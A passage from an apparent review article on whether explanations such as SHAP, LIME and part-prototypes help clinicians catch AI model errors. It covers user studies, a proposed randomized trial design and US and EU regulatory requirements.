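| Reliance | How often people follow the model |
| Catching errors | How often people decide correctly when the model is wrong |

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five explanation methods by asking people to predict a model's behaviour. LIME clearly helped them with tabular data, and a prototype method clearly helped them predict how the model would respond to a changed input. But people's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

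Relying more on advice is easily confused with getting better at catching its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding a written explanation raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people corrected it 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

With a model that is right 80% of the time, these rates would raise the share of correct final decisions from 64% to 67%. The whole gain would come from doctors following a good model more often, so a hospital that measured only overall accuracy might wrongly conclude that the explanations had helped its doctors spot mistakes.

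### Experiments with feature attributions

Karolczak and Stefanowski cite two influential experiments with lay participants. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a linear model, showing some participants the model's weights and others only its estimates. Participants who saw a model with two weights were better at predicting its output. But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing when the model badly mispriced an unusual apartment, possibly because they had too much to read.

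This experiment used tabular data, so it is more relevant to laboratory results than most. Its model was linear and therefore inherently interpretable, and the weights were a faithful explanation because they were the model's actual computation. The result counts against the idea that a faithful explanation, whether from SHAP or a prototype model, is enough for people to catch errors.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people classify product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The tasks used text, and the participants had no special expertise to help them judge the AI's advice.

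Clinicians have taken part in several experiments with tabular predictions. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians decided on blood products for patients before surgery, then could revise their decisions after seeing a model's advice. The advice came alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical explanation. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is 0 if a doctor ignores the model's advice and 1 if the doctor fully adopts it.

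| | Advice only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Doctors shifted their decisions further towards the advice when they saw SHAP values, and further still with a clinical explanation. The study measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, but not whether doctors were right to shift. This matters because a more persuasive explanation does harm when the advice is wrong.

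*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed two drugs for 16 patients. Doses suggested by an AI changed the prescriptions significantly, but adding a simple display of feature importance had no further influence. The doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were did not match how much the explanations had influenced them, so a satisfaction survey would have been misleading.

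Small studies suggest that many clinicians like SHAP. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians reviewed three cases each and rated SHAP's overview charts 4.5 out of 5, counterfactuals 4.2 and LIME 3.1. One clinician praised counterfactuals as "actionable guidance for patient counseling". According to one counterfactual, lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would reduce a patient's risk by 15%. Although the clinicians rated counterfactuals highly, this one could easily mislead a patient, because the model had learned associations and the 15% is not an estimate of what treatment would achieve.

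In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, eight cardiovascular professionals wanted several types of explanation together. Most agreed that SHAP was excellent for a quick overview and often sufficient, but that counterfactuals should be available when a prediction seemed uncertain.

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* asked ten clinicians about explanations of a model that predicts whether COVID-19 patients need a hospital bed. In a thesis from the same project, Orlowska found that clinicians considered SHAP easier to understand than a decision-tree explanation. They followed the model 86% of the time, although only half of the cases were correctly classified. If this means that half of the predictions were wrong, the clinicians accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones, even if they accepted every correct one. They might have accepted just as many without explanations.

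### What doctors do when the model is wrong

The larger experiments on this question used images. In one, described by Michigan Engineering, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of respiratory failure from X-ray cases. Some clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, which lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a starting level of 73%. When clinicians also saw highlighted areas of the X-ray that revealed the bias, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The two drops were not statistically different.

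The form of an explanation can matter as much as its content. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students examined chest X-rays with different kinds of explanation of an AI's predictions. Written explanations led them to rely too much on the AI, but text combined with a heat map was the most useful. Explanations did harm when the prediction was correct but the explanation was wrong. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students found a simpler attribution method clearer than SHAP, though much of that preference was for text over charts.

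Clinical experience offers some protection against bad AI advice. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study in which lay people and primary care clinicians diagnosed skin diseases from images. The lay people trusted a language model's explanations whether the explanations were right or wrong. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which seems to describe the same research, reports that fluent explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 21%. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors, whose accuracy held steady.

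According to MIT's account, clinicians also did best with the prediction alone. Digital Health Insights reports that their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction and by 17.7% when an explanation was added, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study is therefore stronger evidence that explanations didn't help clinicians than that explanations made them less accurate.

These findings carry over only partly to doctors who read tables. A radiologist can check a highlighted shadow by looking at it, whereas someone reading a table has to know what a combination of laboratory values means. Results from lay participants probably overstate how easily a familiar blood test would mislead a specialist. They may be a better guide to how a doctor would respond to a table of 2,000 genes, since few doctors have any intuition about those. The pattern is consistent across both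 kinds of data, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarizes it by saying that explanations change how much weight clinicians give to advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

### Experiments with examples and prototypes

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations that show similar cases with explanations from LIME. Half of the 26 participants used census data to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the others guessed people's professions from short biographies. Each participant made 16 decisions alone, then repeated them with a model's help. Eight of the model's predictions came with LIME explanations and eight with the two most similar cases from the training data. The model was wrong in three of each eight.

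LIME did not improve people's accuracy and led them to accept more wrong predictions. When shown similar cases, they accepted fewer wrong predictions, and their decisions were more accurate than those of either people or the model alone. Participants' think-aloud comments suggest that the similar cases helped partly because they were easy to set aside while forming an opinion. The comments also suggest that it helped to see the model's prediction and the true answer for each case, because participants could check whether the model had been wrong about someone similar.

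This is encouraging for prototypes, but MEDIC's explanations list conditions without the outcome of the patient they came from, so a doctor couldn't use them in the same way. The study was also small. On the income task, 13 people each saw three wrong predictions with each kind of explanation, which gives 39 decisions per kind. Almost three-quarters of the participants were experts in machine learning or used it often, and the study did not recruit clinicians. Chen, Liao and colleagues also point out that Wang and Yin had found the opposite, with examples doing worse than feature attributions, though with different examples and tasks.

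In *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) recruited lay people online to judge six part-prototype networks trained on photographs of birds, cars, and wild and domestic animals.

| Question | Lowest-scoring network | Highest-scoring network |
|---|---|---|
| Does the prototype show a relevant part of the subject? | 51.8% | 95.2% |
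| Does the matching part of the new photograph look similar? | 31.7% | 43.0% |
| Can people predict the model's decision? (five networks) | 48.8% | 96.0% |

Participants found most prototypes clear, but they judged fewer than half of the matches similar, even for the best network. Their scores for predicting the model's decision are probably too high, because they saw a class number and a similarity score beside each prototype and could often work out the answer without looking at the pictures. The researchers had also removed every photograph for which the ten closest prototypes did not reproduce the model's decision.

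Karolczak and Stefanowski cite this study as evidence that prototypical parts improve interpretability, but it did not compare them with feature attributions. The study's results also give a reason to doubt that mismatches are useful warnings. The network with the best matches classified at least 70% of photographs correctly, yet people judged 57% of its matches dissimilar, so many of those mismatches probably came with correct predictions. Another study that Karolczak and Stefanowski cite found that people preferred examples to feature attributions, but it used images, text and audio rather than tabular data.

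In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested a part-prototype network with clinicians. Nine sonographers and one doctor estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first unaided, then with the network's predictions, and finally with both its predictions and its prototypes.

| | Alone | With predictions | With predictions and prototypes |
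|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

Appropriate reliance here means following the model when it was more accurate than the clinician and not following it when it was less accurate. The predictions clearly helped, but the prototypes' effects on error, agreement and appropriate reliance were all small enough to be due to chance. The prototypes significantly increased only clinicians' confidence. Every clinician saw the prototypes last, so practice could also explain some of the improvement.

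Individual clinicians differed widely from these averages. After seeing prototypes, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Clinicians who found the prototypes helpful tended to improve more, unlike in the prescribing experiment, where clinicians' opinions of the explanations did not match how much the explanations influenced them. With only ten participants, though, this is weak evidence. The group's comfort with using such a tool in practice fell from 4.3 out of 5 at the start to 3.5 by the end.

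The network's average error was 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates. A good explanation should then make clinicians rely on the network more, but the prototypes barely did. The result may not apply to MEDIC, because a sonographer can see whether two scans look alike, while a doctor reading MEDIC's explanation has to compare lists of ranges.

### A trial of prototypes against SHAP

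None of these experiments shows whether prototypes or SHAP values are better at helping doctors catch a model's errors on clinical tables. A randomized trial could find out:

1. Train one prototype model on a clinical table, after removing any column that reveals the outcome. Choose test cases from patients whose data played no part in training.
2. Give each doctor 24 cases, including eight that the model got wrong. These should be the model's own errors, drawn from a larger pool so that the result doesn't depend on eight unusual patients.
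3. Randomly assign each doctor to see the prediction alone, the prediction with prototypes, or the prediction with SHAP values for the same model. Present both explanations in the same format and at a similar length, so that the trial doesn't just measure a preference for text.
4. Record each doctor's decision before and after the advice.
5. Compare how often the final decision is correct when the model is wrong. Report how often doctors reject correct predictions as well, because a doctor who rejected everything would catch every error.

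The trial would need far more doctors than most earlier studies had. Suppose doctors correct 40% of the model's errors with SHAP and 50% with prototypes. An 80% chance of detecting this difference requires about 390 decisions on wrong predictions in each group, or 49 doctors making eight each. But one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other, and with a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, each group would need about 83 doctors, for a total of roughly 250. The X-ray experiment had 457 clinicians, so a trial of this size is possible.

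Using the same model in every group isolates the effect of the explanation, but it does not test whether a hospital should choose a prototype model. To test that, a fourth group could use the most accurate black box available, with SHAP explanations. Another group could see each prototype's conditions marked as met or unmet, to test whether the marks make mismatches more useful.

### What the rules require

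The main US and EU rules require information that helps people use or challenge a system's output. Developers can choose how to provide it, and none of these rules requires an inherently interpretable model.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it revised in January 2026. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of validation, along with the relevant information about the patient.

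This review would be easier with GMLVQ than with MEDIC, because a doctor can check GMLVQ's arithmetic. A black box that doesn't meet the condition can still reach the market, but the FDA can regulate it as a medical device.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Such a system must be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It must also allow human oversight, which includes helping users stay aware that they may rely too much on its output. The experiments above suggest that adding an explanation does not by itself achieve this. The requirements for AI in medical devices were due to apply from August 2, 2027, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and Council agreed to postpone them to August 2, 2028.

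The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. This right covers a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision that seriously affects them is based solely on automated processing. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a credit-scoring case that handing over a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that it might be enough to show how different personal data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does.

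This right often doesn't apply in medicine because a doctor usually makes the final decision, so the human oversight that protects patients can also weaken their claim to an explanation. But in another credit case in 2023, the same court treated a score as an automated decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. A patient might be able to argue the same about a hospital whose doctors almost always follow the model.
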